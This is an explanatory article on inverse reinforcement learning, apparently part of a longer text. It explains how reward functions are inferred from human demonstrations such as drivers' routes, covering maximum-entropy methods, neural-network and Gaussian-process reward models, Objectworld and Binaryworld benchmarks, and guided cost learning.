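# Deep inverse reinforcement learning and the problem of identifying rewards from human behaviour

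## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what does it try to recover?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they did, such as the routes a driver took over a year. It tries to recover a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation, or to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for what the person prefers. The name comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from behaviour, and deep inverse reinforcement learning represents that function as a neural network. Economists have long studied nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and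 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two literatures together.

### A driver's routes as a decision problem

Suppose a phone records every trip that one driver makes across a city. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) uses records of this kind from around the world, and its set-up also applies to a single driver.

The *state* $s$ is the road segment the car is on, and the *action* $a$ is the turn the driver takes at the end of it. The *dynamics* $T(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability that the next state is $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. On a road map, a left turn leads to one known street, so that probability is 1, but the next state is less certain when flying a helicopter in wind. States, actions and dynamics together make up the *environment*. A *trajectory* is one recorded trip, written as a sequence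 of states and actions, and the *demonstrator* is the person who made the trip. Most papers call this person the "expert", whether or not they are skilled. The *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the driver takes each turn on each segment.

The remaining terms concern what the driver wants. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ scores a single step. For someone in a hurry it might be minus the number of minutes the segment takes, while another driver's reward might also count hills, traffic or scenery. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$, so a value near 0 describes a driver who looks no further than the next corner. (Barnes and colleagues leave discounting out and let the reward stop at the destination.) The *value function* is the total discounted reward that the driver can expect from state $s$ onwards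 by following the policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big]$$

The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')$ is the same total when the driver takes action $a$ first and then follows the policy. The *advantage* $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ measures how much better that action is than the policy's average from the same state. The environment, reward and discount factor together form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there.

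Action values matter here because people consider later rewards as well as immediate ones when they choose. Turning into a slow side street that leads to a fast road has a low immediate reward but a high action value, and a driver's choice to turn reflects the action value. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) regard separating what a person gets now from what the person expects to get later as the fundamental challenge of the field.

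The forward problem is to find the best policy given an environment and a reward. In chess, for example, the reward could be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines the inverse problem as finding the reward that best explains a set of trajectories, given the environment without its reward. Part of this is estimating the policy, which can be done by counting. The fraction of the driver's visits to each road segment that end in a left turn approaches the true probability of turning left there as the number of trips grows, provided that every segment keeps recurring. Inferring the reward from the policy is a different kind of task, and more trips on the same roads do not help with it.

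### Soft optimality

To infer a reward from behaviour, one needs an assumed rule that links the two. The classical rule is perfect optimality. The value function then satisfies Bellman's equation,

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big],$$

and the driver always takes the action that attains the maximum. Real trips fit this badly. A driver who takes the ring road four days out of five and cuts through town on the fifth violates the rule, unless the two routes happen to tie exactly. There is a technical objection too. As Cao and colleagues point out, the optimal action does not vary smoothly with the reward. It stays the same over a range of rewards and then jumps, which gives little guidance to an algorithm that improves its guess in small steps.

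Much of the later work therefore assumes *soft optimality*: better actions are exponentially more likely but never certain. Formally, the driver maximises reward plus a bonus for variety. The bonus at each step is $\lambda$ times the policy's entropy $H_\pi(s)$, which is the average of $\log\frac{1}{\pi(a \mid s)}$ over the available actions, each weighted by its probability. Entropy is largest when all actions are equally likely and zero when one action is certain. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives the consequences for $\lambda = 1$, and the same steps work for any positive $\lambda$. At a single state, the driver picks probabilities to maximise

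$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) + \lambda H_\pi(s).$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, shows that $Q(s,a) - \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$ must be the same number for every action. It follows that

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\lambda\big)}.$$

Putting these probabilities back into the objective gives the value of the state. Together with the definition of $Q$, that makes the *soft Bellman equation*:

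$$V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials acts as a smoothed maximum, exceeding the largest action value by at most $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the number of actions. $Q$ and $V$ are now "soft" because they include the variety bonuses still to come.

Suppose the ring road has an action value of −10, the town route −12, and $\lambda = 1$. The driver takes the ring road with probability 0.88 and the town route with probability 0.12. The soft value of the junction is about −9.87, slightly above the value of the better route because of the bonus. With $\lambda = 2$, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the probability of taking the ring road approaches 1. Only the difference between the two action values affects the choice, so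 adding 5 to both would not change the probabilities.

The two formulas combine into $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda\big)$. An action's soft advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is therefore $\lambda$ times the log of its probability. Behaviour reveals soft advantages directly and rewards only through them. The soft advantage is never positive, because $V$ includes the bonus for the current step, whereas the ordinary advantage averages to zero under the policy.

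Kang also proves that, for a fixed reward and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the soft Bellman equation for the forward problem has exactly one solution. Repeatedly applying the equation to any initial guess for $Q$ converges to that solution, because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

Economists derive the same probabilities by assuming that the driver always takes the best option, but has private reasons that day which the observer cannot see. They assume that the effects of these reasons follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. Kang shows that the two accounts give identical probabilities for every trajectory, so an observer could not distinguish a driver who varies at random from one with hidden reasons, however much trip data they had. This result does not establish whether either account describes real people well.

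### Why not simply copy the driver?

A simpler option is to skip the reward and fit the policy directly, by training a classifier to predict the driver's turn from the road segment. This is called imitation learning or behavioural cloning. Rawat and Rust observe that it does not require assuming the driver is optimising anything. This approach may be sufficient if the roads stay the same.

Arora and Doshi credit Russell with this argument for recovering the reward: even a slight change in the dynamics can make a policy useless, while the reward carries over. Suppose the city closes a bridge. The copied policy still sends the car towards the bridge, and it contains almost no information about the side streets the driver never needed. A reward that captures how the driver weighs travel time against hills and traffic still applies, and solving the forward problem on the altered map yields new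 routes.

Economists know a version of this reasoning as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who objected in 1976 to using models fitted to past behaviour to predict the effects of government policy. In a passage that Cao and colleagues quote, he argues that such models consist of people's optimal decision rules, that these rules change with circumstances, and that any change of regulation will therefore alter the model. Cao and colleagues conclude that in inverse reinforcement learning, valid predictions in a changed environment may require the specific reward that people face, rather than just any reward that fits their observed behaviour.

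Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily, with so little variation that past data could not show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead used car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then simulated alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that purely descriptive models can also predict the effects of some policies when the historical record contains enough variation. Recovering the reward is therefore most useful for policies with no close precedent in that record.

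Rewards can also be more compact than policies. The correct turn at a junction depends on the driver's destination, so a table of turn probabilities needs an entry for every combination of segment, turn and destination. A table of rewards needs only segments and turns, with a small adjustment at the destination. Only the smaller table is practical on the road network that Barnes and colleagues use, which has some 200 million states. They compute the reward of every stretch of road once, store the results, and run a fast route search for each request. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) makes the general claim, describing the reward as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in Alexander, 2018, *Learning from humans*, The Gradient).

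Sometimes researchers want to know the reward itself. One of Kang's examples is a health economist who watches physicians choose treatments and wants to know how they implicitly weigh risk against benefit. A program that only predicted the next prescription would not show how they make that trade-off.

All of these uses need the right reward, but even if we knew a driver's policy perfectly, many different rewards would explain it equally well. A method can reproduce every recorded trip and still mispredict the route the driver will take once a bridge closes.

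### From Kálmán to weighted sums of features

Researchers in other fields studied this problem before it reached machine learning. In 1964 Rudolf Kálmán asked whether someone observing an optimal controller can recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost it minimises. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s; Cao and colleagues mention work by Thomas Sargent that tried to explain wages through changes in the demand for labour. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, posed the problem for machine learning, partly to help build computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand.

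Two years later Ng and Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning. They characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Since that set is large, they chose the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Alexander explains that they also penalised large rewards, which pushes the reward for most states towards zero. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, solves the problem efficiently.

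A separate number for every state is workable only in small environments. For larger ones Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features:

$$r(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s)$$

A designer chooses each feature $\phi_i$ to measure, such as the length of a road segment or its speed limit, and the algorithm learns only the weights $w_i$. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) builds on the same form. Its example is driving, where people trade off many things at once and would struggle to say how much weight they give each one.

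When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is also a weighted sum, $w_1\mu_1 + \dots + w_k\mu_k$, where $\mu_i$ is the discounted amount of feature $i$ that the policy is expected to accumulate. Two policies that accumulate the same amounts therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are. A learner that matches the demonstrator's totals will do as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward, even if its estimate of the weights is wrong. Matching the totals therefore helps with imitation but not with recovering the weights.

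Early applications achieved a lot with hand-chosen features. Arora and Doshi describe a system that learned an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features, then used the learned reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, trained a model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers. The model could infer a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the likely destination of a half-finished trip.

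The form has a limit that no amount of data removes. Suppose a driver is looking for parking, and each street has two yes-or-no features: whether it is near the office and whether it has a free space. A street is worth 1 to the driver if both are true and 0 otherwise.

| Near the office | Free space | True reward | Closest weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | −0.25 |
| yes | no | 0 | 0.25 |
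| no | yes | 0 | 0.25 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 0.75 |

No choice of weights reproduces the third column, even with a constant added to the sum. The first row requires the constant to be zero. The second and third rows then require both weights to be zero, but the fourth requires them to add up to 1. The last column shows the least-squares fit, which assigns a positive reward to a street near the office with no free space, so a planner using this reward would steer the driver towards full streets.

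A designer could make the sum work again by adding a third feature, "near the office and free", but would have to know in advance which features to combine. Twenty yes-or-no features form 190 pairs and have over a million possible combinations of values.

In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner tested the same weakness in a simulated grid world with coloured objects. A cell's reward is positive if the cell is within three steps of one colour and two steps of another, negative if it meets only the first condition, and zero otherwise. A method restricted to weighted sums of features recovered this pattern poorly. A small neural network given the same features came much closer, because its inner layers can form the combinations that a designer would otherwise have to supply by hand.

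## How can a neural network learn a reward when the environment can be solved exactly?

Training a neural network usually requires examples of the right output, such as photographs that people have already labelled. No such examples exist for rewards, so a reward network needs an error signal that comes from behaviour alone. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues derived such a signal in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) for rewards that are weighted sums of features, and Wulfmeier and colleagues later used it to train a neural network. Both methods need an environment that is known and small enough to solve, meaning that a computer can calculate how a softly optimal demonstrator would behave under any candidate reward.

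### The probability of a whole trajectory

The derivation is simplest on a road map, where each turn leads to one known street. It leaves out discounting and sets the randomness parameter $\lambda$ to 1.

Ziebart and colleagues start from Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the predicted trips accumulate the same feature totals, on average, as the recorded ones. Many probability distributions over trips satisfy it, and some of them favour particular routes for no reason connected with the features. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, which has no preferences beyond those that the matching requires. Finding it means maximising $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$ over all trajectories $\tau$, with one multiplier $w_i$ to enforce the match for each feature. Setting the derivative to zero shows that $\log P(\tau)$ equals $\sum_i w_i f_i(\tau)$ plus a constant,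 where $f_i(\tau)$ is the total of feature $i$ along the trajectory. The multipliers act as reward weights, so the sum is the trajectory's total reward $R(\tau)$, and

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}.$$

The sum $Z$ runs over every possible trip with the same start and destination. Trips with equal total rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trip about 2.72 times as likely. The formula also removes the degenerate answer of zero reward everywhere. If people are assumed to act optimally, that answer explains any behaviour, because no action is worse than another. Under this formula, it makes all trips equally likely, which usually won't match real records.

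Soft optimality leads to the same distribution. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) shows this by multiplying the probabilities of the individual turns. The log-probability of a turn from $s$ to $s'$ is $r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$. Summing these over a trip cancels the intermediate values and leaves $R(\tau) - V(s_0)$ if the value at the destination is zero. So $\log Z$ is the soft value of the starting point. The argument requires that every trip ends and that no loop is so rewarding that the driver would circle it forever.

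Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the formula with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first turn. The formula gives each route a probability of one third. An older rule scored each turn by the best route that follows it, so it rates the two possible first turns equally and gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each. The soft Bellman equation corrects this by adding $\ln 2$ to the value of the shared turn for the choice that follows. A drawback of the formula is that it counts two routes as full alternatives even if they differ by only one side street. Tran and colleagues describe several corrections that transport researchers use for overlapping routes.

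### The error signal

Given $N$ recorded trips, the average log-likelihood of a reward is

$$L(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\tau_i) - \log Z.$$

Suppose the reward of one state $s$ rises slightly. The first term grows in proportion to $\mu_D(s)$, the average number of visits to $s$ in the demonstrations. The second grows in proportion to $\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$, the number of visits that the model predicts, because differentiating $\log Z$ weights each trajectory's visits by its probability. The gradient is therefore

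$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(s)} = \mu_D(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(s)].$$

A state's reward should be higher if people visit it more often than predicted, and lower if they visit it less often.

Suppose drivers choose route A over route B 80% of the time. An untrained model with both rewards at zero predicts 50% for each, so the error signal is +0.3 for A and −0.3 for B. Adding these errors to the rewards makes A's reward 0.6 higher than B's, and the predicted share of A rises to 65%. Adding the next errors, +0.15 and −0.15, raises it to 71%. Learning stops when the predicted share is 80%, which requires $e^{r_A - r_B} = 0.8/0.2 = 4$, or a reward difference of $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$.

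The data determine only the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 0.693 and −0.693 fit perfectly, but so do 10.693 and 9.307. Because the two errors cancel, training never changes the sum of the rewards, so their final level depends only on their starting values. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the maximum-entropy principle as resolving the ambiguity of the reward. In this example, the principle selects one distribution over trips, but infinitely many rewards produce that distribution. The weights are unique only if no combination of features has the same total on every trip.

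If every driver takes route A, the predicted share approaches 100% but never reaches it, so the reward gap between the routes keeps growing without end. Wulfmeier and colleagues penalize large network weights in their objective, which stops this growth.

### When actions have random outcomes

Ziebart and colleagues extended their formula to random transitions by multiplying $e^{R(\tau)}$ by the probability of each transition along the trajectory. They presented this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how it fails using an example with two paths. The safe path always reaches a goal worth 1, while the shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a state worth −100.

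Without discounting, the safe path has weight $e^1 \approx 2.72$, the successful shortcut has half that, and the failed shortcut has almost none. The extended formula predicts that a third of trips take the shortcut and that practically all of them succeed. No policy could produce this result, because half of all shortcut attempts must fail. Gleave and Toyer point out that with strong enough discounting, the formula favours the shortcut over the safe path. Fitting a reward this way means attributing real people's caution to something other than risk.

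*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) introduced the form that avoids this. The entropy of a trajectory includes the randomness of both the person's choices and the environment. Causal entropy counts only the randomness of the choices, each conditioned on what the person knows at the time. Maximising it gives the soft Bellman equation, which averages over the possible outcomes of each action before comparing actions. The shortcut then has an action value of −49.5, against 1 for the safe path, so the probability of choosing it is about $10^{-22}$. When transitions are certain, the environment contributes no entropy and the two forms agree.

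Snoswell and colleagues partly defend the original form. They rigorously derive the extended formula as the distribution that matches the demonstrated features while staying as close as possible to the environment's own randomness. They also find that the published algorithms only approximate the predicted counts, and that exact counts improve the learned rewards. But computing the counts exactly does not change the formula, so Gleave and Toyer's objection still applies.

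### From visitation counts to network weights

In a neural network, the reward of a state is $r(s) = g(x_s; \theta)$, where $x_s$ holds the features of the state and $\theta$ the network's weights. The chain rule turns the count difference into a gradient for the weights:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_s \big(\mu_D(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]\big)\,\frac{\partial r(s)}{\partial \theta}.$$

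Wulfmeier and colleagues count the visits in the demonstrations once, and then repeat five steps.

1. The network takes in the features of every state and outputs a reward for each, which forms a reward map of the environment.
2. Soft value iteration solves the environment for these rewards. It fixes the value of the goal at zero and applies the soft Bellman equation to all states until the values stop changing. The soft policy follows from these values.
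3. A forward pass predicts the visitation counts. It places a probability of 1 on the starting state and moves that probability through the policy and the dynamics one step at a time, removing whatever reaches the goal. Summing over the steps gives $\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$.
4. Subtracting the predicted counts from the demonstrated ones gives an error for every state.
5. Backpropagation, the standard method for tracing an error back to a network's weights, converts these errors into a weight update.

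The second and third steps avoid listing trajectories. With five actions, there are about 95 trillion action sequences of length 20, but value iteration stores only one number for each state or state-action pair. Backpropagation does not need to pass through the planner, because the derivative of $\log Z$ is the predicted count. Wulfmeier and colleagues state the 2008 trajectory formula, but their second step averages values over next states, so the algorithm computes the causal-entropy policy.

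A network shares its weights across all states, so an error in one state changes the reward in every state with similar features. This lets the network assign rewards to states that no demonstrator visited, but it also limits what the network can fit. If routes A and B had identical features, their rewards would be equal, the errors of +0.3 and −0.3 would cancel in the weight update, and the model would keep predicting 50%.

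When the reward is a weighted sum of features and transitions are deterministic, the log-likelihood has no false peaks where gradient ascent could get stuck, but this is not guaranteed when the reward is a network. Gleave and Toyer add that the original justification, which relies on matching feature totals, does not apply to nonlinear rewards, though maximum likelihood still justifies the gradient and the method appears to work well in practice.

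### Gaussian processes and logical rules

Other nonlinear reward models came before neural networks. The most flexible approach is to learn a separate reward for every state, but Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* that these values can't predict rewards in a new environment without demonstrations. Predicting those rewards requires a rule that connects rewards to features.

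Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used a statistical model in which states with similar features have similar rewards. The similarity of states $i$ and $j$ is

$$k(x_i, x_j) = \beta \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_m \Lambda_m (x_{im} - x_{jm})^2\Big),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much rewards vary overall and $\Lambda_m$ sets how much feature $m$ matters. The algorithm learns rewards at a chosen set of support points and fills in all other states from their similarity to those points. It maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations plus a term that favours simple reward functions, and it learns a small $\Lambda_m$ for features that turn out to be irrelevant. The cost is a matrix inversion at every update, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of support points. A trained neural network has no support points,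 so computing a reward takes the same time however many demonstrations it learned from.

A second approach builds new features out of logical combinations of given ones. Levine and his co-authors had tried this a year earlier in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version that also infers how many combinations the reward needs. They tested it on Objectworld, the grid of coloured objects that Levine and colleagues had introduced and that Wulfmeier and colleagues later used. Choi and Kim's true reward follows the rule described earlier, with values of 1 near both relevant colours, −2 near only the first, and 0 elsewhere. Their method learned four features:

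| Condition | Learned weight |
|---|---|
| Near colour 1 and near colour 2 | 8.61 |
| Near colour 1 but not near colour 2 | −11.53 |
| Near colour 1, not near colour 2, and less than 9 cells from colour 3 | −7.29 |
| At least 9 cells from colour 3 | 0.51 |

A person can read and check this table, which is harder with a Gaussian process or a neural network. The first two rows recover the true rule. The other two involve colour 3, which does not affect the true reward. For a cell near colour 1 but not colour 2, the learned reward is −18.8 if an object of colour 3 is within range and −11.0 if not. The 2010 method needed 21 features for the same task.

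### Measuring success by expected value difference

Levine and colleagues, Choi and Kim, and Wulfmeier and colleagues all score a learned reward by its *expected value difference*. They find the best policy under the learned reward $\hat r$, let it act in the environment, and measure how much true reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. In Choi and Kim's version, which averages over all states in the set $S$,

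$$\text{EVD} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\Big(V^{\pi^*_r}_r(s) - V^{\pi^*_{\hat r}}_r(s)\Big).$$

Here $\pi^*_r$ and $\pi^*_{\hat r}$ are the optimal policies for the true and learned rewards, and the subscript on $V$ means that both policies are scored using the true reward. A score of zero is perfect. Computing the score requires the true reward, which is known in simulations but not for real drivers.

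The score measures the quality of decisions rather than the accuracy of the reward. In the two-route example, the correct gap is 1.386, but with a learned gap of 0.01 the best policy would also take route A and score a perfect zero. Researchers also apply the learned reward to new random maps to make the test harder. They call this transfer, although the rules of movement stay the same and the objects change places.

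### Objectworld and Binaryworld

Objectworld is a 32 by 32 grid in which an agent can step in any of four directions or stay put. The features describe the distance to the nearest object of each colour, and most colours can be irrelevant to the reward. In the version by Levine and colleagues, each action has a 30% chance of moving the agent in a random direction. Wulfmeier and colleagues instead describe demonstrations in which 30% of the actions are random.

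These set-ups test different things, because slips are part of the dynamics given to the planner, while random actions come from the demonstrator. Soft optimality describes random actions only roughly, because it makes mistakes less likely the more reward they lose, whereas the probability of a random action doesn't depend on how much reward is lost.

With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the Gaussian process of Levine and colleagues consistently learned rewards that performed as well as the true one. In the comparison by Wulfmeier and colleagues, it also produced a good model from few demonstrations, while a network with two hidden layers needed more to match it. Both methods handled irrelevant colours, though the network overfitted slightly more as their number grew. A Gaussian process assumes from the start that nearby feature values have similar rewards, which is largely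 true in Objectworld, while the network has to learn this from data.

In Binaryworld, designed by Wulfmeier and colleagues, states with similar features can have opposite rewards. Each cell is randomly red or blue, and its nine features are the colours of the 3-by-3 block centred on it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. In a pattern with four blues, changing any of the five red cells to blue makes the reward negative, and changing any of the four blue cells to red makes it zero. A model that infers a state's reward from the states with the most similar features will therefore be wrong unless it has seen almost all of the 512 possible patterns.

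For a network the rule is easy to represent. Its first layer can add up the blue cells to get a count $n$. If the two non-zero rewards are 1 and −1, four simple units are enough to compute the reward exactly:

$$r = [n-3]_+ - 3[n-4]_+ + 3[n-5]_+ - [n-6]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that their network reconstructed the reward with high accuracy, in an example with 128 demonstrations. The Gaussian process got some familiar patterns right, but was inaccurate on patterns it had never encountered and needed more demonstrations to do well. Choi and Kim's method also did poorly, since logical combinations can express "exactly four blue" only by listing the patterns one by one.

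Binaryworld is designed to suit neural networks, so the result shows that they do better on some rewards, but not that they are better in general. It also does not show that every kind of Gaussian process would do poorly. Jin and colleagues stacked two Gaussian processes, with the first learning new features for the second, and reported better results than existing methods on both Objectworld and a binary world, using few demonstrations.

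Wulfmeier and colleagues also replaced the hand-made features with a raw map of which object stood in which cell. A five-layer network, with 3-by-3 filters in its first two layers, had to learn distances and neighbourhood patterns from this map. It needed more demonstrations than the networks given hand-made features, but its performance approached theirs. It could not have beaten them, because the true rewards were calculated from those features. Learned features might have an advantage on real camera images, where hand-made features discard information.

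### The cost of solving the environment

All these methods solve the environment again at every update. Objectworld has 1,024 states and five actions, so one pass of value iteration updates only 5,120 action values. A robot arm with seven joints, each divided into 100 positions, has $10^{14}$ states even without counting joint speeds. Someone must also supply the dynamics, which are easy to read off a road map but hard to write down for a hand gripping a cup. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011) pointed out that computing a near-optimal policy for each candidate reward is hardly possible in large or continuous systems. Ziebart and colleagues, working with a known network of over 300,000 road segments, sped up training by considering only a fixed set of reasonably good paths. When the dynamics are unknown or there are too many states to list, the predicted visitation counts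 must be estimated from sampled trajectories.

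## How are a reward network and a policy trained in turn when it cannot?

When a robot arm pours almonds, no computer can solve the environment exactly, because the arm's joint angles and speeds vary continuously and nobody has equations for how almonds slide out of a cup. In such cases researchers alternate between training the reward network and training a policy that acts in the environment. The policy's trajectories replace the visitation counts that a planner would otherwise calculate.

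### Estimating a sum over all trajectories

Under the maximum-entropy model, the log-likelihood of a reward is the average total reward of the demonstrations minus $\log Z$. The average depends only on the recordings, but $Z$, the *partition function*, sums $e^{R(\tau)}$ over every trajectory the environment allows. Training needs the $\log Z$ term because without it, a network could improve the objective forever by giving every state a higher reward. Higher rewards also raise $Z$, so a demonstration's reward counts only relative to the rewards of other trajectories.

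*Importance sampling* estimates such a sum from a limited number of examples. It draws trajectories from some distribution $q$ and averages a corrected value:

$$Z = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}\left[\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{q(\tau)}\right] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{e^{R(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

Dividing by $q(\tau)$ makes up for the fact that the sampler produces some trajectories more often than others.

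In the earlier example with two routes, we can fit drivers who choose route A 80% of the time with rewards that make $e^R$ equal to 4 for A and 1 for B, so $Z = 5$. If a sampler picks each route half the time, a trip on A gives an estimate of $4/0.5 = 8$ for $Z$ and a trip on B gives $1/0.5 = 2$, which average to 5. If it picks A 80% of the time, every trip gives exactly 5, so one trip is enough. If it picks A only 1% of the time, a trip on A gives 400 and a trip on B gives about 1.01. More than a third of batches of 100 trips will then contain no trip on A, and those batches will give an estimate of about 1.01.

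The best sampler therefore produces trajectories with probability proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$, as a softly optimal policy does. This seems circular, since finding that policy means solving the forward problem. The solution is to improve the sampler and the reward together, a little at a time.

Sampling also removes the need to know the dynamics. When transitions are random, the model's and the sampler's probabilities for a trajectory contain the same transition probabilities, and these cancel in the ratio. The only probabilities left are the policy's action probabilities, which the program can compute. This cancellation uses Ziebart and colleagues' extended formula for random transitions, so Gleave and Toyer's objection to that formula still applies where outcomes are very uncertain.

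### Guided cost learning

Earlier methods fixed the sampler in advance. Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, for example, sampled trajectories uniformly. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, trained the sampler instead. They write everything in terms of costs, which are negative rewards. With the signs changed, their objective for a network with weights $\theta$ is

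$$L(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_\theta(\tau_i) - \log \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)},$$

where $\tau_i$ are demonstrations and $\tau_j$ are samples. Writing $w_j$ for the ratio $e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}/q(\tau_j)$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{\partial R_\theta(\tau_i)}{\partial \theta} - \sum_{j} \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}\,\frac{\partial R_\theta(\tau_j)}{\partial \theta}.$$

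This is the same comparison of demonstrated and predicted behaviour as before, but the prediction comes from weighted samples. In the two-route example, suppose there are 50 sampled trips on each route, with a weight of 8 for each trip on A and 2 for each trip on the other route. A then has 80% of the total weight, which is the share the model predicts.

Training then alternates as follows.

1. The controller, which is the policy in this method, starts out either random or roughly tracking the average demonstration.
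2. The robot runs the controller a few times and adds the trajectories to a pool.
3. Gradient steps update the cost network, using the demonstrations and the whole pool.
4. A policy update moves the controller towards lower learned cost plus an entropy bonus, with a limit on how far it may move. Training then returns to the second step.

For the fourth step, Finn and colleagues fit a linear approximation of the dynamics around the robot's current motion and compute a better controller for that approximation. Each cost update therefore needs only a few new runs, five per round in the simulated tasks, instead of solving the forward problem in full.

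Because the pool mixes samples from many successive controllers, the weights use the average of all those controllers' probabilities. Finn and colleagues also add the demonstrations to the samples. Without them, the network can keep lowering the cost of the demonstrations while the estimate of $Z$ barely changes, so the objective is unbounded. The true probability of a demonstration is unknown, so they approximate it with a Gaussian distribution fitted to the recorded trajectories.

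They checked this on a simulated point mass with 40 demonstrations from known distributions. The full method came close to the average and spread of the true trajectories. Leaving out the importance weights gave a similar average but far too much spread, and leaving out the entropy bonus gave no spread.

A neural network can fit a few dozen demonstrations in many ways, so Finn and colleagues add two penalties to the objective. The first favours costs $c$ that change at a steady rate along a trajectory:

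$$g_{\text{lcr}} = \sum_t \big[(c_{t+1} - c_t) - (c_t - c_{t-1})\big]^2.$$

The second applies only to demonstrations and is meant for tasks that consist of reaching a goal, where the cost should fall as the person gets closer:

$$g_{\text{mono}} = \sum_t \big[\max(0,\; c_t - c_{t-1} - 1)\big]^2.$$

Finn and colleagues say this encourages a strict decrease, though the printed formula penalises a step only if the cost rises by more than 1. In simulated reaching and peg-insertion tasks, the first penalty improved results in all four settings tested and the second in three. Without the first, the simulated arm never got the peg into the hole. Both penalties make the learned cost easier to use, but they are based on assumptions about what costs usually look like, not on evidence about what the demonstrator wanted.

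### Plates and almonds

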